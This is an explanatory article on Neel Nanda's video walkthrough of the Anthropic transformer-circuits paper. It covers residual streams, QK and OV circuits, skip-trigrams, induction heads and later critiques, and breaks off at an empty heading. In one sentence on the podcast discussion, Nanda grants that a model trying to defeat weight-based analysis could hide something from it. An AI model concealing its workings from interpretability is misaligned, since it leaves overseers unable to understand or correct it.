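# Neel Nanda's Video Walkthrough of "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits"

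## The paper, the video and the background they assume

*A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* is a nearly three-hour video from October 2022 in which the researcher Neel Nanda reads through and comments on a long technical paper he co-wrote at the AI company Anthropic. The paper, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that trained neural networks run. Researchers in that field work from a network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on a particular input. The paper is about transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most other large language models.

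Nanda dates the video to 14 October 2022 in the index of his website, *Mechanistic Interpretability*. On 25 October he linked to it from LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety. The post consists of an introductory paragraph and a disclaimer. He wrote no summary of the video, so anyone who wants his comments has to watch it or piece them together from notes he published elsewhere.

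In the introduction, Nanda calls the paper the coolest he has had the privilege of working on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He therefore recorded his stream of consciousness while reading it. He wanted to point out which parts deserve more attention than they get and which are a bit of a waste of time, explain the passages he found most confusing, and say which findings he thinks do or do not replicate, meaning whether they hold up when other people repeat the work.

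Nanda said in a comment under the LessWrong post that he recorded the video in a single take with no preparation, as something he could do in the evening when he was low on energy. He had left Anthropic by then and spoke only for himself. He stressed that the paper was a team effort and that he did not necessarily expect the other authors to agree with any specific thing he said. Where the video differs from the paper, it gives one author's later, unfiltered opinion. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2023, he introduced Nanda as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build the field and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

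### From a sentence to a prediction

Both the paper and the video assume that the audience knows how a transformer works. Take the sentence "Ralph will keep it in mind."

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. In the paper's models, the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, which usually includes the space before the word. Without that space, less common words often split into several tokens. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space before it but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The sentence "Ralph will keep it in mind." therefore reaches the model roughly as "R", "alph", " will", " keep", " it", " in", " mind" and a full stop. At each position, the model has to predict the next token from the ones so far. After " in", for example, the right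 answer is " mind".

The first step is the embedding. The model looks up each token in a large table and gets back a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. If t is a column of 50,000 entries, all zero except for a one in the row that belongs to the token, then the look-up is a matrix multiplication:

x_0 = W_E t

Here W_E is the embedding matrix. At this stage the vector at " in" holds information about the word "in" and perhaps its place in the sentence, but nothing about "keep".

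The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which in a standard transformer alternate between two kinds. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run side by side. These heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions, and each one copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights, summing to one, that determines how much a position draws from itself and from each earlier position. For example, a head working at " in" might put most of its weight on " keep" and bring over information that makes " mind" a more likely next token.

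An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as long as the vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. For the first attention layer and the MLP layer after it, leaving out some rescaling steps,

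x_1 = x_0 + Σ_h h(x_0)

x_2 = x_1 + m(x_1)

where h runs over the heads and m is the MLP layer. The running total at each position is what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, and their account of attention heads rests on it.

After the last layer comes the unembedding. The model multiplies the final vector at " in" by a matrix W_U and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

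p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Adding 1 to the logit of " mind" multiplies its odds against any other single token by about 2.7. The paper analyzes logits, and hardly ever probabilities, because logits are easier to break down by component. The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so a logit, unlike a probability, can be written as a sum in which each component's direct contribution is a separate term.

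Elhage and colleagues begin with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Its logits are W_U W_E t. Since no information moves between positions, the model's prediction at " in" depends only on that token, and the best it can do is learn how often each token follows it. These adjacent-pair (bigram) statistics are enough to guess "Obama" after "Barack", but they help little with " mind", because many other tokens follow " in" more often. To do better, the model needs attention so that it can use the earlier token " keep".

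### What the paper set out to do

Anthropic published the paper on 22 December 2021. Elhage and colleagues begin by noting that people keep discovering new capabilities in large language models, some of them harmful, years after training. They propose to reverse engineer the models, much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. The Distill Circuits thread had attempted this for InceptionV1, an image recognition network, but nobody had made a comparable attempt on language models.

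"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" begins with the smallest models that might show anything interesting, transformers with at most two layers and only attention heads in those layers. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers. The team calls the removal of the MLP layers "a very dramatic simplification" and gives two reasons for it. Attention heads have no counterpart in the image networks that the Circuits project had studied, so it made sense to look at them in isolation. The team had also had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

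Once a head's attention pattern is fixed, everything else the head does is matrix multiplication, so one can multiply matrices from different layers to find their combined effect. The nonlinear function inside an MLP layer prevents this. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that analyzing an MLP layer would probably require interpreting its neurons one at a time, and it reports few neurons that could be interpreted.

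Elhage and colleagues also left out biases (the constant terms that layers add) and layer normalisation (a rescaling step). They regard these omissions as superficial, since biases can be folded into the weights, as can layer normalisation up to a variable scaling factor. The MLP layers are a larger omission, because they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that their methods could cover less than the remaining third of a normal model, and they present the work as a starting point.

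Within those limits, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that a one-layer model amounts to statistics on pairs of adjacent tokens plus a large table of patterns like "keep … in mind". The paper also reports that a two-layer model can combine heads into what it named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

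The paper has 25 authors. Its byline marks Elhage, Nanda and Catherine Olsson as core research contributors, and Chris Olah led the project and drafted the text. The statement of contributions credits Olah and Nanda with the analysis of the toy models, which drew heavily on earlier experiments by Elhage, Olsson and others. It also credits Nanda with clarifying the team's thinking about how attention heads combine, and with "major pedagogical improvements to the draft". He had therefore already worked on making the material easier to learn when he made the three-hour walkthrough ten months later.

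The paper came with a set of exercises, and its sections link to six informal videos on the theory and results for models of zero, one and two layers. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the team asks viewers to treat the recordings like talks on early results at a research group meeting, and warns that errors are very possible. The team made the videos for colleagues at other institutions, and the finished paper superseded the first couple. Even so, one early reader on LessWrong watched the whole playlist and recommended it as a way into the research. Nanda's walkthrough differs mainly in its timing. The earlier videos show the team's thinking before the paper was finished, whereas Nanda goes through the published text with most of a year's hindsight.

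### What to study and what to skip

On 18 October 2022, four days after the date he gives for the video, Nanda published a reading guide for newcomers, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. It is the closest written equivalent to the opinions he set out to give in the video. He sorts the papers into four levels of priority and puts "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" in the first because, he says, it explains how to break a transformer into pieces that people can understand individually.

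Nanda wants readers to engage deeply with all the ideas in the paper's overview of transformers. These include the residual stream and the division of each attention head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends there. The overview also contains an approach to reverse engineering that is easy to miss on a first reading. Elhage and colleagues pick two ends that people already understand, such as the input tokens and the output logits, and study the product of the matrices along a route between them. They mostly avoid trying to work out what every intermediate vector in the network represents.

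Nanda next lists skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A changes the chance that C follows B, as in "keep … in mind". He asks readers to understand why attention makes these patterns so easy to learn, and why they bring certain errors that a single head cannot avoid. He then wants readers to know how induction heads work, what kind of cooperation between heads they need, and why a one-layer model cannot form them.

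By contrast, Nanda suggests skimming or skipping tensor products and eigenvalues, which he says have "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper". How good that advice is depends on how the paper uses each of them.

Tensor products are notation. Elhage and colleagues write A ⊗ W for an operation in which the matrix A mixes information across positions while W transforms the vector at each position. Applied to vectors x_j, the result at position i is

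Σ_j A_ij W x_j

and a reader who is happy with that sum can ignore the symbol for most of the paper. It becomes harder to ignore in the part on two-layer models, where the formula for a second-layer head's attention scores uses two tensor products at once. A newcomer who has skipped the notation will need somebody to explain that formula in words.

The paper uses eigenvalues as evidence that heads copy. Many heads appear to copy, in the sense that attending to a token raises that token's own logit, and the authors wanted a single measure of this for each head. They took the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the logits and looked at its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A positive eigenvalue here means that some weighted mix of tokens raises the logits of that same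 mix. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were significantly copying by this measure. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit, so the authors treat the measure as strong evidence of copying but not proof. They later use it to check their theory of induction heads. A reader who skips the eigenvalues can still follow the theory but has to take one of the main checks on it on trust, which seems reasonable for a first reading.

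Nanda expected the video to be very useful to people who would rather watch than read, and advised everyone else to look up the relevant part when a passage in the paper confused them. Two years later, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he kept the same list of what to study and what to skip, but added that he had heard the video works best after reading the paper. He also recommended more preparation, saying that to get the most out of the paper, a reader should be able to program a basic transformer such as GPT-2 from scratch.

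The outline above covers much less than that. Nanda has also written for people without that background. He published a guide to the prerequisites the day before the LessWrong post, and in December 2022 he added *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, because the field's jargon was scattered across papers that weren't written as introductions.

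## How attention heads move information

### The residual stream

Each position has its own residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In his glossary, Nanda compares the stream to a shared memory because layers have no other way to pass on information. He adds that a layer's output often goes unused until two or more layers later.

Many researchers call these vectors embeddings at every layer of the model. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because it suggests that the vector at a position is about the token there, when much of it may concern other tokens. Nanda gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in". The embedding of " Tower" is the same whichever tower the text is about. Some layers later, the stream at " Tower" may also encode that this is the Eiffel Tower and that it is in Paris. A head at " in" can then copy the location from " Tower".

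Because layers only ever add to the stream, one can work out how any layer affects any later one. Suppose an early layer writes W_O a into the stream, where a is a vector it has computed, and a later layer starts by multiplying the stream by W_I. If x is everything else in the stream, the later layer receives

W_I (x + W_O a) = W_I x + W_I W_O a

The product W_I W_O of a later layer's input weights and an earlier layer's output weights shows how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

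The stream also carries information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. Each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these communicate through it with another 100 times as many in the later layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that the model stores many things in overlapping directions, which they call superposition, and they expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading something from the stream and writing its negative. Attention heads can share the stream more easily because each usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of it and never interact.

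### Where a head looks and what it writes

Textbooks describe an attention layer as joining the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplying that vector by one large matrix. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" splits the matrix into blocks, one per head, and shows that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs. This justifies studying one head at a time.

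Let x_i now stand for the residual stream at position i when the head reads it. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each source position j by W_K to get a key. Roughly speaking, the query describes what kind of source is wanted and the key describes what a source has to offer. The head scores each pair by taking the dot product of the two, which, leaving out a constant scaling factor, is

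s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

A softmax, the same step that turns logits into probabilities, then turns the scores for position i into the attention pattern:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where k runs over position i and all earlier positions. The head also multiplies each source by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value. It averages the values using the weights A_ij and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O. The order of these steps makes no difference to the result, so the output at position i is

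h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

The four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O have now been combined into two, W_QK and W_OV. On AXRP, Nanda pointed out that doubling W_K and halving W_Q would change nothing, so keys and queries don't matter on their own and only their combined matrix W_QK does. The same is true of values and W_OV. No one would run a model in this form, because it is far slower. In most of the paper's models, W_OV is a 768 by 768 matrix, while applying W_V and then W_O passes everything through only 64 numbers.

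The vector W_OV x_j does not depend on i, so every destination that attends to " keep" gets the same vector from it, scaled by the attention weight. The attention weights depend on W_QK, and the vector the head moves from each source depends on W_OV. Tracing W_QK back to the input tokens gives the QK circuit, and tracing W_OV back to the input tokens and forward to the logits gives the OV circuit.

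The softmax is also the only nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model twice on the same text, recording the attention patterns the first time and reusing them the second. With the patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. On AXRP, Nanda likened the patterns to wiring that the model sets up anew for each input. But if a token changes, an unfrozen model computes new patterns, and the old linear function no longer describes it.

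In the paper's tensor notation, the whole head is A ⊗ W_OV, which is equivalent to the sum above but easier to multiply through several layers.

### Expanding a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, the stream that the heads read is just the embedding, W_E t_j, where t_j is the column that picks out the token at position j. The logits at position i are

W_U (x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W^h_OV x_j)

where h runs over the heads. Multiplying out gives

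W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

Path expansion writes the logits as a sum of terms, one for each path through the model. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits. As in the model with no layers, it can contribute only bigram statistics, and in practice it fills in whatever the heads leave out. Each head adds one more term, so a layer of 12 heads gives 13 terms. A second such layer would bring the total to 169. Nanda agreed on AXRP that nobody could sensibly interpret every path in a larger model. He recommends choosing meaningful endpoints and studying only the important paths between them.

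In each head's term, the matrix in brackets is the OV circuit. It is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry tells how much full attention to one token would raise or lower the logit of another. The QK circuit, W_E^T W_QK W_E, is a table of the same size that holds the attention score for every pair of destination and source tokens. (It leaves out position, which some heads rely on heavily. One head in the paper attends mainly to the current or the previous token, whatever they are.)

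Together, the two tables give skip-trigrams. If " in" has a high score for " keep" in the QK table, and " keep" has a large effect on " mind" in the OV table, then the head implements "keep … in mind". Elhage and colleagues searched for large entries and found many such patterns, including "Israel … K" followed by "nes", the start of "Knesset". They also found heads that partly specialise in split words like "Ralph". Such a head attends from the fragment "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

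A skip-trigram is crude because it applies wherever the first token appears earlier in the text, so it also pushes the prediction after "Keep the dog in" toward " mind". The tables are also large, at about 2.5 billion entries each. The model stores them in compressed form, and Filan asked on AXRP whether multiplying them out hides something important about that compression. Nanda said he didn't know. He guessed that the compression loses mostly noise, but granted that a model trying to defeat this kind of analysis could hide something from it.

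### Skip-trigram bugs

An attention head determines where it attends separately from what it writes, so some of its errors are unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the head gives " keep" an attention weight of 0.8 from " in" and 0.6 from " at". Suppose also that full attention to " keep" adds 2 to the logit of " mind" and 1.5 to the logit of " bay". The head then adds the following amounts:

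| Current token | Attention to " keep" | Added to " mind" | Added to " bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " in" | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| " at" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The head favors " mind" both times. Changing the attention weights would not help, because they scale both columns together and keep the ratio of " mind" to " bay" at 4 to 3. To get "keep at bay" right, the model needs another path. The direct path could correct the prediction, for instance, if " at" alone favored " bay" over " mind" by more than 0.3. Nanda notes in his glossary that a model can also handle the two phrases with different heads, each with its own OV circuit.

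Elhage and colleagues often saw such bugs in the weights, and offer them as an early example of interpretability explaining a model's failures. They didn't measure how much the bugs reduced the model's accuracy, or check whether larger models have them too. A large entry for "keep … at mind" in one head's tables is therefore weak evidence that the whole model gets the phrase wrong.

### Heads that copy

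Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit directs attention to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. This is a simple way to use context, since a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again.

The count of 10 copying heads out of 12 comes from the eigenvalue test, which Nanda advises newcomers to skip. Each diagonal entry of the OV table is a token's effect on its own logit, and the diagonal entries of any matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues. So if the eigenvalues are all positive, tokens raise their own logits on average.

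A head whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logit of a token it attends to. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonals and inspected the weights by hand, and both agreed with the eigenvalue test. Deciding what counts as copying is harder. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than a particular token, which helps with pronouns and verb endings.

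### Are one-layer models just skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues claim that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, and that one can read the skip-trigrams directly off the weights. They compare understanding the model this way to understanding a very large linear regression or a database. The model contains too much for anyone to hold in their head, but there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery".

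Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, took this as a mathematical claim and showed that it is false. His counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three.

The current token is always Q, so bigrams can't distinguish the strings. A skip-trigram model can only add a contribution from the first letter to one from the second. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favor T over F, with any constant preference for T or F included in a and b. The model gets all four strings right only if a + c and b + d are positive and a + d and b + c are negative. But each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, which can't be both positive and negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can do the task.

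A single attention layer with two heads can. Shlegeris gives them these attention scores from Q, and these effects on the output:

| Source token | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

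In the string that begins ACQ, head 2 puts practically all its attention on A and writes nothing. Head 1 attends only to C and writes T, which is correct. In the string that begins BCQ, head 1 puts its attention on B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C and writes F, which is also correct. The two strings that contain D work the same way.

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a token with a very high score takes attention away from all the others. In head 1, B removes the effect of C and D this way, even though B itself writes nothing. Elhage and colleagues mention in an aside that the attention pattern depends on all the possible source tokens, but they make no further use of this. The path expansion is still exact, because A_ij is the actual attention weight in a given text. It is a mistake, though, to treat a single entry of the QK table as if it determined that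 weight.

Shlegeris thinks that ordinary training could easily find a solution like this one. He gives the hypothetical example of a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, when Python keywords are present, attends strongly to them and writes nothing. Someone reading the head's skip-trigrams from the weights would never learn that it writes nothing in Python files. His evidence from trained language models was informal. Participants in a Redwood research program had looked into the matter, and he summed up their results by saying that skip-trigrams and bigrams describe the model somewhat but not excellently.

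Chris Olah, who led the work on the paper, welcomed the example and said he hadn't realized that attention could produce this behavior. He understands it as competition between skip-trigrams. The QK table measures how strongly each skip-trigram competes for attention, much as a binding affinity measures how readily one protein attaches to another. A protein with a higher affinity can block a weaker one, but the affinities are still real and worth knowing. This seems right as a defense of the tables, but it also means accepting Shlegeris's main point, because one can't tell what a skip-trigram will do in a given text without knowing what it is competing against.

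Shlegeris and Olah disagree more about what to conclude. Shlegeris doubts that anyone will understand models without reference to the data they run on. Olah agrees that such data is useful, but he mostly wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike its training data, and an explanation that fits only a narrow set of inputs may fail there. In his early days at Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He soon had partial explanations, but they failed on ordinary text, where the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things.

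Nanda also replied to Shlegeris. He wasn't sure how much the objection would matter in practice, but he thought it clear that one-layer models don't only do skip-trigrams. He presumed they also do other things, such as favoring nearby sources over distant ones, or detecting from certain tokens that a text is code and making tokens common in code more likely. Another of his examples concerns repeated words. Many heads attend mostly to a special token at the start of the text when no other token is relevant. If a source word scores 10 and the start token scores 0, a single copy of the word already gets more than 99.9% of the attention, and a second copy changes almost nothing. If the word scores 0 and the start token 5, one copy gets about 0.7% and two copies get about 1.3%, so the head's effect nearly doubles. A skip-trigram records only that the word appeared, so it doesn't capture this difference.

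Olah said he planned to add a clarification to the paper and link to the counterexample, but the corrections published with it do not include one on skip-trigrams. In his 2024 reading list, Nanda, crediting Shlegeris, warns newcomers that the paper "somewhat overstates" how fully and mathematically anyone can understand tiny attention-only transformers.

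## Induction heads and how two attention heads combine

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer's heads read from the residual stream after the first layer's heads have written to it. Elhage and colleagues call this "composition". It lets a pair of heads do things that no collection of skip-trigrams can.

### Three kinds of composition

A later head can use an earlier head's output to form its queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, and V-composition changes what information it moves from them.

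Let e_i be the embedding at position i and o_i the sum of what the first-layer heads have added there. A second-layer head reads e_i + o_i, so its score for source position j is

(e_i + o_i)^T W_QK (e_j + o_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK o_j + o_i^T W_QK e_j + o_i^T W_QK o_j

The term with only embeddings compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. The term with o_j alone comes from K-composition, the one with o_i alone comes from Q-composition, and the last comes from both at once. The paper's formula with two tensor products is the same expansion, with each term in the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. Here A_q describes how earlier heads moved information to the destination, A_k describes how they moved it to the source, and W describes how the later head compares the two.

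For V-composition, suppose that an earlier head g moves something from position k to position j, and a later head h moves it on from j to i. Summed over all the stops in between, this adds

Σ_k (A^h A^g)_ik W^h_OV W^g_OV e_k

to the stream at i. A single head with attention pattern A^h A^g and OV matrix W^h_OV W^g_OV would produce exactly the same thing, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Two previous-token heads, for example, combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Of the 169 paths through a model with two layers of 12 heads, 144 are virtual heads. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head like this, because their effect passes through the softmax.

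### The induction circuit

Small two-layer models seem to use composition mainly to build induction heads. In the sequence START, A, B, C, A, where START is the special token that opens every text, B is a good guess for the next token because it followed A last time.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position, this head puts its attention on the preceding token and writes the identity of that token into the current position's stream. The stream at B then holds both "this is B" and "preceded by A". In the second layer, the induction head at the final A turns its own token into a query for positions marked "preceded by A". With some invented scores, it finds the following:

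| Source position | Mark from the previous-token head | Score from the final A |
|---|---|---|
| START | none | 4 |
| First A | preceded by START | 0 |
| B | preceded by A | 8 |
| C | preceded by B | 0 |
| Final A | preceded by C | 0 |

After the softmax, B gets about 98% of the attention. The head's OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, so the logit of B goes up. One step earlier, at C, there was no previous C to match, so START, with its score of 4, would get about 95% of the attention. Real induction heads also attend mostly to START when there is no match, and they copy almost no information from it.

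This is K-composition, because the mark reaches the induction head through its keys. If W^prev_OV is the OV matrix of the previous-token head, the mark adds

e_i^T W_QK W^prev_OV e_(j−1)

to the score, and training has made this large when the token before the source is the same as the current token. The head needs no stored knowledge that A goes with B, so it can continue a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

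A one-layer model can't do this in general. Compare START, A, B, C, A with START, A, C, B, A. The next token should be B in the first sequence and C in the second. Leaving position aside, a one-layer head scores each source token using only that token and the current one. Both sequences contain the same tokens and end in A, so the head's output is the same for both. Positional information would help if repeats always came at a fixed distance, but in ordinary text they don't. Some one-layer heads complete "R" with "alph" after an earlier " Ralph", but only because their weights store that particular word.

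Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key from the position before:

k'_j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_(j−1)

where the model learns a, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. A key can then reflect the preceding token without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, meaning that their predictions kept improving as they saw more of a text. Ordinary one-layer models hardly do so. Deeper models with the change developed it earlier in training than usual.

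Q-composition is another way to build the circuit. As the illustrated guide *Induction heads* explains, an earlier head can copy the position of the first A to the final A, and the later head can then attend to the position after the first A. Such heads seem to form less easily. They also need positional information in the residual stream, but some models supply it only to queries and keys.

### The evidence, and a correction

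Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of heads in one two-layer model composes. For K-composition between an earlier head g and a later head h, the score is

‖W^h_QK W^g_OV‖_F / (‖W^h_QK‖_F ‖W^g_OV‖_F)

The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is high when h reads from the directions that g writes to. Q-composition replaces W^h_QK with its transpose, and V-composition replaces it with W^h_OV. The team subtracted the score expected of random matrices of the same shape, and most pairs of heads scored below that baseline. The only significant composition in the published diagram was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token.

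To check that the second-layer heads perform induction, the team fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow which is no help on such a text, yet the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is strong evidence that they perform induction, but it doesn't show how. The eigenvalue test supports the proposed mechanism, since the matrices for matching and for copying both had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head.

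The team also checked whether virtual heads might matter together even though no single one stood out. They froze the attention patterns from a normal run and ran the model again with the heads adding nothing to the stream, which left only the direct path. Next, they added what each head would output if it read only the embeddings. Finally, they let the second-layer heads read the first layer's output as well. This brought in the virtual heads but improved the predictions only slightly. Because the frozen patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition, the experiment shows only that V-composition mattered little in this model.

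After publication, the team found a bug in the library that had computed the composition scores. The library reordered matrix products to save time. Reordering AB as BA leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top right corner and B has a single 1 in its top left, AB is zero and BA is not. The faulty score happened to measure whether an induction head's query uses the same directions that the previous-token head writes to, so it showed the induction circuit and hid most other composition.

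The bug affected only one diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Chris Olah later wrote that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in this model, which they had picked because it looked like the simplest example of composition they could find.

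*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a harder test of the simple account, which Redwood Research ran on another two-layer model. The researchers chose texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. When they gave the induction heads an unrelated text instead, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the inputs that a given account treats as relevant and measured how much of this increase was reversed. If the account were complete, the loss would return to 0.160.

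| What the induction heads may use | Queries restricted | Keys restricted | Values restricted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: own token for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average attention of the other first-layer heads to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
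| Also, for queries, heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account does worst on queries, which it builds from the current token alone. Redwood suspected that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as in "X A B … X A", and allowing for the last three tokens helped considerably. So the full circuit seems to involve more heads and more context than the worked example, but much of what is added still searches for similar earlier passages. The 35% figure didn't surprise some of the people who discovered induction heads, who had guessed fairly close to it when Redwood asked them beforehand.

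### Can a head copy any token?

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger raised a different problem. Induction is supposed to work for any tokens A and B, but a head has limited capacity to carry information about them. In a two-layer model that Nanda trained, the residual stream has 256 dimensions and each head's value vectors have only 32. The residual stream at B has to hold both B and a copy of A, and the head then has to convey which of some 50,000 tokens B is using 32 numbers.

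Roger proposed two ways a model might cope. In the first, A and B occupy separate parts of the stream, and the heads copy compressed versions of both. A can lose a lot of detail, because a rough match is enough to find the right place, but B must keep enough detail for the model to predict it. In the second, the previous-token head writes A with its sign flipped, so the stream at B holds B − A. The induction head copies this to the final A, where A is already present, and the sum is B. This works only if A comes through both copying steps accurately enough to cancel.

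Roger tested Nanda's model on random sequences of the form "… A B … A" and measured how much more likely the model rated B than when he shuffled everything before the final A. Induction worked for almost every token, but much better for some than for others. The differences were about as large when he varied A as when he varied B. That counts against the first proposal, which predicts larger differences for B. Tokens similar to B also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B. The increase dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbor, but only slightly from the nearest neighbor to the fifteenth nearest. He concluded that neither proposal explains the results well.

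Copying is still possible in so few dimensions. If every token has its own direction in the 32-dimensional space and all the vectors have the same length, each vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. Copying B can therefore raise B's logit the most, even with 50,000 tokens packed closely together. The logits of similar tokens will also rise, as Roger found, but this doesn't explain why the boost falls so sharply after B and then levels off. His results are a good reason to treat "A B … A → B" as an idealization of what the weights do.

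### A mechanism and a behavior

The term "induction head" has two meanings. Elhage and colleagues used it to describe a mechanism, the pair of heads in a small model. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study large models, whose weights are much harder to analyze, so they defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. Under their definition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

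In March 2023, a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood objected in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that many people cite the small-model circuit to explain a head in a large model that has only passed the behavioral test. The test may not show what the head usually does. Its random text contains nothing useful except repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text might fall back on induction. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for working out which name comes next in a sentence contains four heads that score in the top 10% on both tests. Two of them affect the prediction directly, and the other two send information to them through further heads. Nanda's glossary uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behavior.

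Olah disagreed in part. He thought most induction heads were primarily induction heads, although his main evidence was informal and came from looking at what they do on many random pieces of text. He also distinguished a head that does several unrelated things from one that does a single thing researchers have described imprecisely. For example, a supposed golden retriever detector that responds to floppy ears on several breeds still detects one thing. He pointed out that the 2021 paper had described the two-head circuit as only the minimal way to build an induction head, and had mentioned heads that match longer passages.

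Redwood's results fit this defense fairly well for small models, but they don't resolve the objection about large ones, where a high score on random tokens doesn't show what the mechanism is. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a small two-layer model and more complex in larger ones.

### What larger models do

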